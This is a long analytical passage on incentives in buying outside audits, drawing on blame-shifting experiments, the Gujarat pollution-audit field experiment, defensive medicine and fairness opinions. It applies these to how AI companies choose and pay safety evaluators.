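In California, delegating to a deputy who could choose only who the victim would be cut the chooser's punishment by about a quarter. In Zurich, where the deputy could choose freely, delegating cut it by 70%. The deputy's punishment in California nearly doubled, even though the deputy could not make the split fair. When the deputy only pressed a button, the chooser's punishment fell by a similar amount, but the deputy's barely rose. That version had only 32 recipients, and the fall in the chooser's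 punishment was statistically significant in only one of Oexl's two tests.

So weak intermediaries give some protection from blame, but much less than intermediaries with real discretion. An experiment by Lucas Coffman, which both papers discuss, also suggests that distance from the victim reduces blame even if the intermediary has no choice. A player could take $10 from an intermediary who would otherwise have shared it with a poorer player. Observers punished this less than keeping $10 from the poorer player directly, even though taking the money left the intermediary with nothing to share.

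In the version where the deputy picked the victim, choosers who delegated earned an expected $7.08, compared with $6.25 for making an unfair split themselves. Yet only 15 of the 40 choosers delegated, while 13 made the unfair split themselves and 12 split fairly. Choosers who expected delegation to spare them more punishment were not significantly more likely to delegate. Oexl suggests that passing a harmful act to somebody else may feel wrong to some people. The deputies underestimated how much blame would fall on them. If evaluators of AI systems make the same mistake, they may charge too little for putting their names on an evaluation.

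In another laboratory experiment, decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating a task to an artificial agent than by delegating it to a person. In the Zurich experiment, by contrast, a die protected the chooser less than a human deputy did. Perhaps people consider it reasonable to delegate to a capable machine, which performs a task rather than picking at random as a die does. If the result for artificial agents holds outside the laboratory, a hospital could avoid some blame by using a diagnostic model, even before it hires an auditor.

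None of these experiments includes an audit. The deputy makes the decision, whereas an auditor normally gives an opinion and leaves the decision to the buyer. Management consultants are a closer comparison because they also advise without deciding. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that blame shifting may be one reason to hire them. Bartling and Fischbacher also quote a firm that supplies temporary executives to struggling companies. The firm promised on its website that the permanent leaders who follow will be "untainted by any residual negative feelings". This shows that the firm thought blame protection was worth advertising, but it doesn't show how much customers pay for it.

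### Choosing not to know

Buyers may also prefer an audit that finds little because a finding would make it uncomfortable to go ahead. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested a simple form of this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). Participants could either take $6 and leave a stranger with $1, or choose $5 each. When they could see all the payments, 74% chose $5 each. In another version, they at first saw only their own payments. The stranger's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, taking the $6 was better for both people. Participants could click a button to find out which was the case, for free.

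About 44% of them did not click. When the two people's interests actually conflicted, 63% took the $6, compared with 26% of those who had seen all the payments from the start. Evidently, many people who would have been generous if they had seen the payments were content not to look.

*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, covers more than 6,500 participants in later experiments of this kind. On average, 40% avoided free information about how their choice would affect someone else. When people could avoid the information, the share who acted altruistically was 15.6 percentage points lower than when they received it automatically. People who asked for the information were more altruistic than those who received it automatically, so part of the pattern is that generous people are more willing to look. The rest is consistent with people avoiding the information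 so that they have an excuse to act selfishly.

Nobody could punish the participants in Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment, so their ignorance protected only their opinion of themselves. This complicates the predictions about motive, because a hospital that leaves the hardest questions out of an audit's scope may not be thinking about lawsuits. Its managers may just want to install the model with a clear conscience. The remedy also differs, because the threat of a lawsuit can make people avoid written findings, whereas in these experiments showing the information to the person who had to decide was enough.

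### When fear of blame improves judgement

People who expect to answer for a decision sometimes respond by deciding better. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed decades of psychological research on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). In a typical experiment, researchers tell some participants that they will have to justify their judgement to somebody, and tell others that it will stay confidential. They then compare how prone each group is to familiar errors of reasoning. Accountability alone had no consistent effect. It reduced some errors, left others unchanged, and made a few worse.

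People who knew their audience's views tended to adopt them, which is an easy way to win approval. Those who did not know them had to anticipate objections from several sides, which made them more self-critical. People also thought harder if they learned, before making up their minds, that they would be accountable. If they learned it afterwards, they put their effort into defending what they had already decided.

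People who had to explain how they reached a decision generally weighed the evidence more evenly, while those who would be judged by the outcome were more likely to persist with a failing investment, presumably because only success could still vindicate them. Accountable people also sometimes tried so hard to overlook nothing that they gave weight to irrelevant facts and made worse predictions.

Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought when people know in advance that they will face an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also care about accuracy, ask about the decision process, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask. This is the best experimental evidence that a buyer who fears blame may want a thorough audit. A hospital executive who expects questions from a well-informed court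 has to prepare for them. An executive who answers only to a board that plainly wants the model installed only needs to find an auditor who agrees with the board.

There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this to audits. First, answering for a process in the experiments meant explaining one's own reasoning, whereas an organisation can often show that it followed a procedure by producing a certificate, even if nobody reasoned about it. Second, real blame often depends on results, so a hospital whose model harms nobody may never have to explain how it chose its auditor. The Zurich recipients took 0.24 points from a chooser whose deputy turned out to be fair and 1.31 from one whose deputy turned out to be unfair, though both choosers had delegated in the same way.

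### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

The laboratory experiments studied people who hand over decisions. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat studied auditors and also measured the harm that the audits were supposed to prevent.

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat decided that ordinary inspections were failing to control industrial pollution. It ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

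*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the scheme's safeguards, which were respectable on paper. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to renew its certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could keep the same client for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and could close a factory that filed no report or whose report revealed a violation.

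The low price of audits was a sign that the safeguards weren't working. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300. The factories that later served as the comparison group reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but taking and analysing the required samples at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors must have been filling in figures without measuring everything. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely read them. Industry sued unsuccessfully to have the requirement abolished, on the grounds that the regulator did not follow up on the reports.

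The factories were in much the same position as the strongly protected hospital in the worked example, because they needed a report that showed compliance and a fabricated one served as well as a real one. But buyers were not all alike. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence, from a companion paper, that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

### What the experiment changed

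The researchers worked with the regulator and studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half the factories, chosen at random, were put under new rules for the audits of 2009 and 2010, while the rest continued to hire their own auditors. The new rules had four parts.

- Random assignment. The researchers drew an auditor for each factory, and the factory had to accept the result.
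- Central payment. The auditor received a flat fee from a common fund that the researchers had raised. It was 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover real measurements and leave a small margin.
- Back-checks. A back-check is a second, independent measurement of a sample of an auditor's work, used to score its accuracy. Staff from engineering colleges, which were not allowed to audit these factories themselves, re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning. They used the same methods in the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
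- Accuracy pay, in the second year only. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

To score an auditor, the researchers took the gap between the auditor's reading and the back-check for each pollutant and divided it by the normal spread of the back-check readings to make the pollutants comparable. They then averaged these scaled gaps, giving air and water equal weight. An auditor whose readings matched the back-checks exactly scored zero.

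Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some factories still under the old rules. The auditors there had no warning that this might happen, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported under each system with what an independent team found.

### Fewer false reports

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found that 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The auditors were apparently inventing figures low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the audits than in the back-checks.

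The new rules reduced that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. As a rough estimate from these figures, auditors caught at most 35% of the readings that the back-checks found to be over the limit under the old rules, and at most about 86% under the new ones. These are upper limits because some of the violations that the auditors reported may have been false alarms. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. In the reformed group, 39% of the auditors' readings for particles still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

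In the second year, 15 of the 34 active audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported differently depending on who had hired them. Within the same firm, a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance if the factory was under the new rules, so the improvement did not come mainly from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. When the researchers also took the back-checks into account, which left far fewer readings, the same-firm estimate was smaller and no longer statistically significant by the usual standard.

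The result matters for the question of motive because nothing in the new rules made factories want to learn more about their own pollution. Most of them would presumably still have preferred a lenient report, but they could no longer choose who wrote it.

### Less pollution, where penalties were likely

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories, including those that had never submitted an audit. This mattered because around 30% of factories in each group filed no report in a typical year, and the dirtiest factories had the most reason not to. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

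The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, because the regulator rarely took severe action over small violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where its inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where the reading was over ten times the limit. An honest report therefore put mainly the worst polluters at risk of closure or a power cut. The size of the average effect also depends on a few of these factories. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the most extreme readings are capped, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

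Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300 from cleaner air and water. They call the estimate tentative, and it omits some of what factories spent on reducing pollution. They also warn that the effects might fade over a longer period, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

The regulator adopted much of the package. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belonged, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that new guidelines in 2015 made random assignment compulsory. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the guidelines require someone to double-check the auditors' work. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the regulator also followed the advice to pay auditors a fee fixed in advance. Adoption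 shows that the regulator found the rules workable, but only new measurements could show whether they still produce accurate reports without researchers in charge.

### Which part of the package worked

Every factory in the reformed group got the whole package, so the experiment can show that the package worked but not how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some parts would work alone. Without random assignment, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency, whatever the back-checks found. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and skip the measurements, or pass some of the money back to the factory. Without a regulated fee, an assigned auditor might not be paid enough to do the work.

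Accuracy pay began a year after the other reforms, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. The pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group fell steadily through the first year, which fits the finding that the factories were becoming cleaner. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began at the start of the second year, while the comparison group showed no such jump. This suggests that the bonuses made reports more accurate. But the timing was not random, and anything else that affected only the reformed group at the start of that year could have produced the same jump.

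The evidence on back-checks is weaker still. When colleges began to re-measure the comparison factories, audit firms with a recently checked client became more accurate at those factories too, perhaps because they realised they could now be caught there. The researchers call this tentative.

The effect of higher pay is the hardest to assess. The researchers could rule out that auditors were more honest simply because they had more money, since the same firms would then have improved in all their audits. Auditors earned about 21,000 rupees more per audit than under the old system, but doing the work properly cost them about 26,000 more, so the higher pay did not leave them better off. But an auditor who valued the better-paid assignments might have reported honestly in order to keep them, and the experiment cannot separate that motive from the effect of random assignment or of the back-checks.

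The Gujarat experiment leaves a serious gap in the evidence for anyone who wants to copy only one part of its design. For example, it did not test an arrangement in which an AI company pays its evaluator in advance but still chooses the evaluator.

### What transfers to AI

The laboratory experiments involved small sums. In most of the Zurich versions, the heaviest possible punishment cost a player about $17, whereas a hospital executive may lose a career and an AI company may face large damages. Higher stakes would give people a stronger reason to look for protection, but would also give victims and their lawyers a stronger reason to find out who chose the auditor. It is hard to say which effect would be larger. The students also knew that one option was unfair, while a buyer of AI usually takes a risk of unknown size. The experiments therefore make it plausible that an outside evaluator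 can absorb blame, but they don't provide a figure that could be used in the hospital model.

The Gujarat experiment involved real companies, real penalties and a measure of actual harm, so its stakes are less of a problem. But it depended on repeatable measurements. An engineering college could return to the same chimney ten days later with the same instruments and get a comparable number. Some AI audits can be repeated in this way. If an auditor reports that a stroke model misses 4% of strokes on a set of labelled scans, a second laboratory can cheaply run the same version of the model on the same scans.

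Many of the risks safety evaluations are meant to detect are harder to re-measure. No standard instrument shows whether a model would give a novice decisive help with a biological weapon, or whether it would behave differently when it was not being tested. Two evaluators who use the same weak test can agree and both be wrong. Paying evaluators for accuracy might then do harm, because it would reward them for matching the back-checker rather than for finding something the back-checker missed. Some failures are also so rare that a repeat test would probably find nothing, whether or not the first evaluator had been careful.

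Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by David Rahman, in which the employer secretly changes the conditions and watches whether the monitor reports the change. They thought back-checks were a good substitute because pollution varies on its own. An AI risk that nobody can re-measure can't be back-checked, so somebody might instead have to plant a known fault in a model and see whether the evaluator finds it. This would test evaluators only on the kinds of fault that people already know how to plant.

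Gujarat's auditors also knew how to do the job. Measuring suspended particles is routine for a qualified team, and the old system failed because honest measurement hurt the auditors' business. Most of the error disappeared once they had a reason to report the truth. An AI evaluator may miss a dangerous capability because it wants to keep its client, or because nobody yet knows how to test for that capability. Better incentives would help quickly with the first problem. They would help with the second only by making it worthwhile to develop better tests, which takes longer than two audit seasons.

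## Defensive medicine: what fear of liability does to testing

The Gujarat reform changed what auditors gained from accuracy but not the factories' own motives. Medicine offers evidence about the people who order tests. American doctors know that a patient may sue them over a missed illness. That risk has varied between states, years and kinds of patient, so economists can compare how much testing doctors do when a lawsuit is more or less likely.

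Defensive medicine means giving or withholding care to reduce the risk of a lawsuit or complaint rather than to help the patient. It has two forms. In assurance behaviour, doctors do more than they think the patient needs, such as ordering a scan, calling in a specialist or keeping somebody in hospital overnight. In avoidance behaviour, they turn away risky patients or give up procedures that often go wrong. *Physician spending and subsequent risk of malpractice claims* (Jena, Schoemaker and colleagues, 2015) cites a survey of British hospital doctors in which 78% reported practising defensively, most often through tests and referrals. In the same survey, 21% said they avoided high-risk procedures and 9% that they refused to treat high-risk patients.

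### What doctors report

In the best-known survey, David Studdert and colleagues questioned 824 Pennsylvania doctors in 2003, all in specialties where lawsuits are common, such as obstetrics, emergency medicine and neurosurgery. They found that 93% practised defensive medicine. This included avoiding patients with complex medical problems, according to *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access To Medical Care* (2005), a statement from Pew, which funded the survey. *Defensive decision making* (Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues, 2021) cites the 93% figure alongside similar behaviour by managers.

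These doctors had unusual reason to worry because several insurers had just left Pennsylvania and the rest had raised their premiums dramatically, according to *Practicing defensive medicine not uncommon*, a news report on the survey. But the crisis cannot fully explain their answers, because surveys in calmer places have produced similar ones. Jena and colleagues cite surveys in which more than 80% of doctors in Massachusetts and 94% of Italian gastroenterologists reported defensive practice.

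Studies that measure what doctors do, rather than what they report, give much lower estimates of the cost of defensive medicine than some people have claimed. One such claim, quoted by KFF Health News, is that it accounts for 26% of everything Americans spend on health care.

### What happens when the threat of a lawsuit falls

In the 1980s many American states made it harder to sue doctors or limited what a patient could win. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied how these reforms affected the care of all elderly patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme, treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Reforms that directly reduced the liability pressure on doctors cut spending on these patients by 5% to 9%. Deaths and medical complications did not change substantially.

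Later studies of state reforms have given mixed results, and some found no difference in Medicare's costs. The effects of reforms are hard to measure partly because legislators do not pass them at random. *Does patient behaviour drive physicians to practice defensive medicine?* points out that a surge in claims can lead to a new law and also change how doctors treat patients, so a researcher may mistake an effect of the surge for an effect of the law.

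*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber 2019) studies a setting in which some patients could sue and others could not, without any change in the law. Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but they can sue over care at a civilian one. Their families and military retirees can sue in either case.

The two kinds of hospital differ in more than immunity, so Frakes and Gruber isolated its effect by comparing service members with families and retirees, who can sue at either kind. Suppose, as an invented example, that care in military hospitals costs 3% less for families and retirees and 8% less for service members. Immunity would then account for the remaining 5 percentage points. They also used the closure of several base hospitals, which moved many service members from a place where they could not sue to one where they could.

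Both methods gave an estimated reduction of about 5% in inpatient spending. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of an earlier version of the paper, reports that patients who could not sue received 22% less diagnostic testing, a much larger effect. These patients were no more likely to die or return to hospital, although the researchers did not regard this as conclusive.

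This is close to the test of motive that the theory suggested, which was to reduce liability and see whether testing falls without a rise in harm. The result implies that many of the abandoned tests protected doctors more than patients. But service members are healthier than most people, so missed illnesses are rare among them and harm from less testing would be hard to detect. Military doctors are also more likely to earn a salary than to charge for each service, which may change how they respond to the threat of a lawsuit. Doctors who cannot be sued may still lose a promotion over a patient's death, so the study measures the effect of lawsuits rather than of blame in general.

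The usual national figure comes from *National Costs Of The Medical Liability System* (Mello, Chandra and colleagues, 2010), which estimated each component of the liability system's cost separately and added them up, rather than comparing groups of patients. The total was $55.6 billion a year, or 2.4% of health spending in 2008. It includes compensation and lawyers' fees, though later writers sometimes quote it as the cost of defensive medicine alone. *Defensive medicine through the lens of the managerial perspective* reports that defensive medicine accounted for $45.6 billion of the total, or about 2% of health spending, with $38.8 billion for hospitals and $6.8 billion for doctors' services.

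Mello and colleagues cautioned, in a passage quoted by McKnight's, that the defensive part in particular depended on "substantial assumptions and extrapolations". The estimate is at least consistent with the military result, since hospital care accounts for roughly a third of American health spending and a 5% saving there would come to less than 2% of the total. The estimate covers only cost, so it does not show whether the extra care made anybody healthier.

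### A newer estimate from emergency departments

Emergency doctors have a lot of discretion over whether to admit patients with chest pain and no sign of heart disease. Most of these patients can safely go home, but a few are having a heart attack that the doctor has missed, and these cases lead to the largest average payouts against emergency doctors. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* (Quinn, Chung and Kim, 2023) examined almost 1.2 million low-risk visits between 2008 and 2017 and compared admissions with the number of successful malpractice claims in each state and year.

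One more paid claim per 100,000 residents was associated with a 3.7-percentage-point rise in the share of these patients whom doctors admitted. This is a relative increase of 22% from the average share of 16.6%. But one extra claim is also a large change, since the average was only 2.5. The researchers found no such association for patients with a diagnosed heart attack, whom doctors nearly always admit. They had earlier found a similar pattern for low-risk patients who had fainted.

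The contrast with heart attacks supports the idea that fear of lawsuits matters most where doctors have a choice. But both claims and low-risk admissions fell over the decade, and the published model doesn't control for the year. During the same period, better blood tests and decision guides were helping doctors send low-risk patients home, and these would have had little effect on patients with obvious heart attacks. Some of the association may therefore come from two unrelated declines. The study also excluded patients who died within 30 days, so it cannot show whether the extra admissions saved lives.

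### Why surveys suggest more than natural experiments

Much of the gap comes from comparing different quantities. The 93% in Pennsylvania is a share of doctors, while the 5% in the military is a share of spending. If every doctor ordered one defensive test for every twenty useful ones, 100% of doctors would report practising defensive medicine in a survey, but abolishing lawsuits would save about 5% of spending on tests.

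The two kinds of evidence agree more closely when the survey is about tests. According to Jena and colleagues, Massachusetts doctors reported that 20% to 30% of their imaging was defensive, and the military study found 22% less diagnostic testing among patients who could not sue. The patients and tests were different, so the match may be partly luck, but it still suggests that doctors' own accounts are less exaggerated than the headline figure implies.

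Mixed motives explain some of the rest. A doctor may order a scan mainly because it could help the patient and partly because it would look good in court. The doctor can honestly call that scan defensive but would still order it if lawsuits disappeared. A clinical review, also called *Defensive Medicine*, cites an estimate that 2.9% of inpatient costs are purely defensive and another 10.1% are somewhat defensive. Including the second group makes the total more than four times as large.

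Interviews show that doctors use the term loosely. *Defensive healthcare practice* (Lorenc, Khouja and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 studies based on in-depth interviews with doctors, midwives and nurses. Many agreed that defensive practice was everywhere, but few could name a treatment other than caesarean sections that they often gave for that reason. When they talked about unnecessary tests, most seemed more afraid of missing an illness than of being sued. Few described being sued themselves. Only one of the studies was American, so the findings apply less to Pennsylvania than to countries where doctors have less to fear from the courts.

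Natural experiments can also underestimate defensive medicine. Lorenc and colleagues mention that practices which begin as self-protection may become routine. A doctor who learned to order a scan for every headache may keep doing so after moving to a military hospital. Military doctors also treat families who can sue, and may practise the same way with every patient on a ward. Spending figures also hide avoidance behaviour. If fear leads one surgeon to order extra scans and another to refuse risky operations, the effects on spending partly cancel out, although both are practising defensively.

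### Following custom

American courts have usually judged doctors by what other doctors customarily do. Courts used to compare a doctor with others in the same area, but over time state after state adopted a national standard. The change altered which colleagues a doctor had to resemble to avoid liability, without making lawsuits more or less expensive.

Michael Frakes reported in 2013 that after a state adopted the national standard, its rates of various treatments and diagnostic procedures moved towards the national rates, closing 30% to 50% of the gap. He found no evidence that patients' health changed. Frakes and colleagues found in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (2015) that local rates of surgery also moved towards the national rate, especially in rural counties.

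Local rates moved towards the national rate after the law changed the reference group for judging doctors. This is easier to explain if doctors protect themselves by doing what a court will regard as normal than if fear of lawsuits simply leads them to do more. A wish to learn from colleagues does not by itself explain the timing, since doctors could already read about national practice before the change. The evidence isn't perfect, because states may have adopted the new rule just as shared training and guidelines were making medicine more uniform anyway.

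Custom may also explain why larger damages do not always improve care. Frakes and Jena found that reforms such as caps on damages had only a limited effect on the quality of care. They suggest this is because the law judges doctors by the customs of their own profession. A doctor who follows common practice has little to fear from a large award, even if that practice is poor. They found signs that doctors respond more when the clinical standard itself changes.

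For AI audits, this implies that the content of the legal standard could matter more than the size of the penalty. If courts accept whatever evaluations other AI companies run, each company has a reason to run the same ones, whether or not they find much. Higher damages would strengthen that reason without making the evaluations better. But courts might defer less to AI companies than they have to doctors. In most American negligence cases, custom is evidence of reasonable care but does not settle the question. In 1932, a court held a tugboat company liable for going to sea without working radios, although few of its competitors carried them. The court reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. An AI company therefore could not safely assume that running the customary evaluations would protect it from liability.

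### Does the extra care protect the doctor?

Defensive medicine makes sense only if doing more reduces doctors' risk of being sued. Jena and colleagues examined this with records of over 18 million hospital admissions in Florida between 2000 and 2009. They adjusted each doctor's average hospital bill for the patients' ages, diagnoses and other illnesses, then checked whether the doctor faced a malpractice claim over an event in the following year.

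Doctors who spent more on care faced fewer claims. Among internists, who treat adults without operating on them, the yearly risk of a claim was 1.5% for the fifth who spent least and 0.3% for the fifth who spent most. Obstetricians who performed the fewest caesareans had a risk of 5.7%, compared with 2.7% for those who performed the most. The pattern also appeared when the researchers followed the same doctor from year to year, so fixed traits such as a good bedside manner cannot explain it. The researchers had no full measure of how ill the patients were, but sicker patients should raise both spending and the risk of a claim, which would tend to hide the pattern rather than create it.

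This does not prove that assurance behaviour works, although the clinical review *Defensive Medicine* takes it as proof. Jena and colleagues did not know why some doctors spent more. Internists in the top fifth billed about twice as much per admission as those in the bottom fifth ($39,379 against $19,725). Removing the threat of lawsuits changed inpatient spending in the military by only about 5%, so most of the difference between the Florida doctors probably had other causes. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of one extra scan ordered out of fear of a lawsuit.

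It is also unclear how higher spending would prevent claims. Extra tests may catch illnesses, in which case the doctor's fear has helped the patient. Or patients and juries may take a long list of tests as a sign of care, which protects the doctor without helping the patient. A researcher who found that AI companies with more audits faced fewer lawsuits would have the same difficulty. The audits might have led the companies to fix faults, or might only have convinced judges that the companies were careful. To tell which, the researcher would have to measure accidents as well as lawsuits.

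### How an audit buyer differs from a doctor

The medical evidence supports one premise of the analogy with AI audits, that fear of liability leads people to order more tests. Several other premises are weaker.

A doctor who orders a scan for self-protection still has reason to want a sensitive one, because the lawsuit the doctor fears would be over a missed illness. A radiologist also doesn't lose a doctor's business by finding too many tumours, whereas an auditor in Gujarat who found too much pollution at a factory could lose it as a client. An AI company that picks its own evaluator, and can replace it, is closer to the factory's position than to the doctor's.

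A bad result also costs the two buyers different amounts. When a scan shows a tumour, the patient or an insurer pays for the treatment, and the hospital may earn money from it. When an evaluation shows a dangerous fault, the AI company may have to retrain its model or postpone a launch. In the earlier worked example, a hospital facing a repair cost of 150 stopped wanting a perfect audit once blame protection exceeded 0.625. If acting on the finding costs the buyer nothing, as is roughly true for a doctor, that threshold rises to 1, and the buyer wants an accurate test at any level of protection short of complete immunity.

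A hospital can resemble either the doctor or the AI company, depending on whether it has already committed to a model. A hospital choosing between two similar stroke models can respond to a bad audit by buying the other one. If switching costs it only 20, it prefers a perfect audit until protection reaches 0.95, so before the purchase it behaves much like the doctor. Once it has signed a contract, trained its staff and announced the new system, a bad audit becomes expensive.

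NBER's *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, Kessler's summary of his research with McClellan, argues that insurance distorts doctors' choices. A doctor gains legal protection from an extra scan while the patient's insurer pays for most of it, which encourages too many scans. An audit buyer usually pays the auditor's fee itself, so it has more reason to stop when another audit would add little protection. The fee may do little to restrain a large AI company, though, because it is trivial compared with the value of a launch.

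Finally, medical custom grew out of the habits of many thousands of doctors. Most of them wanted their tests to find illness, and most had no power to change the custom. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models. Each can influence what counts as normal, so they could establish a custom of easy tests, perhaps without discussing it.

### Many tests that find little

If the pattern in medicine holds, buyers should therefore order too many customary tests, and if the pattern in auditor choice holds, they should order tests that miss problems. Both can happen at once, because the first concerns the number of tests and the second concerns the share of problems they detect. Which pattern appears should depend on how much protection each additional test provides and whether the buyer gains from a tester who finds little.

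| | One report gives all the protection available | Each customary test adds protection |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer gains nothing from a weak test | Few tests, able to find problems | Many tests, able to find problems but partly unnecessary, as in defensive medicine |
| Buyer chooses the tester and pays for bad news | Few tests that miss problems, as in Gujarat before the reform | Many tests that miss problems |

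An AI company would be in the bottom right of the table if a court or regulator expected a long list of familiar evaluations and could easily tell whether the company had run them, but not how well they worked. The company would then have reason to run every evaluation on the list and to choose a lenient version of each.

A long list of evaluations can look more reassuring than it should. Suppose each of ten evaluations has a 10% chance of finding a particular fault. If their chances are independent, at least one will find it about 65% of the time. If they use similar questions and share the same blind spot, they will all miss the fault whenever one does, and the ten together will find it only 10% of the time. A reader who sees ten clean results cannot tell which case applies.

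In the studies that Lorenc and colleagues reviewed, the change clinicians mentioned most often was extra documentation, rather than extra scans or operations. A midwife in one study described writing "screeds and screeds to cover yourself". Such notes can help the next doctor, but they do not detect illness, and a doctor can write more of them without any risk of discovering something unwelcome. An audit of a company's written policies is more like these notes than like a scan.

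To recognise that an evaluation programme is both excessive and inadequate, a researcher would need to measure how many of its tests could be dropped without missing any known fault, and how many deliberately planted faults the whole programme catches. The programme would be both if many tests could be dropped and it caught few of the planted faults. Adding more tests of the same kind would make such a programme more expensive, and perhaps easier to defend in court, but not much better at finding faults.

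## Records from other industries that buy outside opinions

Buyers in some older markets for outside opinions may hope for leniency, unlike a doctor who orders a scan. Researchers have studied several of these markets using share prices, test results and interviews.

### What shareholders lost when an auditor failed

In November 1990 Laventhol and Horwath, the seventh-largest accounting firm in the United States, filed for bankruptcy while facing many lawsuits over its work. Shareholders in its clients could no longer expect to recover much by suing it over false accounts. If shareholders valued that protection, as Wallace's insurance explanation implies, the clients' shares should have fallen on the news.

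Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams tested this in *The Insurance Hypothesis and Market Prices* (1994) by comparing the return on each client's shares with the return predicted from the movement of the whole market. The shares did worse than predicted, especially at companies that had recently gone public. Shareholders in those companies stood to lose the most valuable legal claims, because American law lets buyers of newly issued shares recover money from an auditor without proving that the auditor meant to deceive them.

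Other explanations also fit. A firm facing so many lawsuits may have done poor audits, so the news could have made investors trust its clients' accounts less. This would also explain why the shares of newly listed companies fell furthest, since investors know least about those companies and depend most on their accounts. The clients also had to find and pay a new auditor at short notice. Because the news reached all of them at once, anything else that hurt similar companies that week could have affected the result.

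In 2005 American prosecutors considered bringing a criminal charge against the accounting firm KPMG over tax shelters, and a charge might have destroyed the firm. This later case avoids part of the problem because the alleged offence concerned tax advice, so it revealed less about the quality of KPMG's audits. Brown, Shu, Soo and Trompeter reported in 2013 that the shares of KPMG's audit clients fell on news that made a charge more likely and rose when the firm settled. The effect was stronger at clients in financial trouble, whose shareholders were most likely to need somebody to sue. The case does not fully isolate the value of insurance, because clients would also have had to replace KPMG if it had collapsed.

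Both studies concern shareholders who might want compensation. They don't show that managers wanted an excuse.

### A letter for the board

When company directors buy or sell a whole company, they pay for a fairness opinion, which is closer to an excuse. It is a letter in which an investment bank or valuation firm states that the takeover price is fair to shareholders from a financial point of view.

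American boards had a strong reason to want such letters after *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union, a company that leased railway cars, had approved its sale at $55 a share after a meeting of about two hours, without reading the agreement or seeing a proper valuation. The chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, had suggested the price himself. The Supreme Court of Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, held that the directors had been grossly negligent in failing to inform themselves, even though the shares had been trading at only about $38. The case was settled for about $23.5 million.

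The court said that the law did not require a fairness opinion. But getting one would have been an easy way for the directors to show that they had informed themselves, and lawyers concluded that boards should get them. The valuation firm Marshall & Stevens, which sells fairness opinions, still lists "mitigating potential shareholder litigation risks" among their benefits in *Strategic Importance of Fairness Opinions* (2025), alongside better decisions and stronger negotiation.

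In 1986 Delaware allowed companies to excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many did. Demand for fairness opinions did not then collapse, as it should have if directors had wanted them only to avoid such damages. Kisgen, Qian and Song (2009), in *Are fairness opinions fair?*, found that 80% of the companies being bought between 1994 and 2003 and 37% of the companies buying them obtained one. Directors still had to worry about embarrassment, accusations of disloyalty and court orders to stop a deal, and by then a board that skipped the opinion would have looked unusual.

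Kisgen and colleagues also compared deals with and without an opinion. For companies being bought, an opinion made no difference to the deal's outcome. Buyers with an opinion paid a smaller premium over the market price, and an even smaller one if several advisers had given opinions, which suggests that some boards used the advice to bargain. Yet buyers with an opinion had a 2.3% lower share return when the deal became public, particularly if they were paying a high premium. Shareholders may have taken the opinion as a sign that the board expected trouble.

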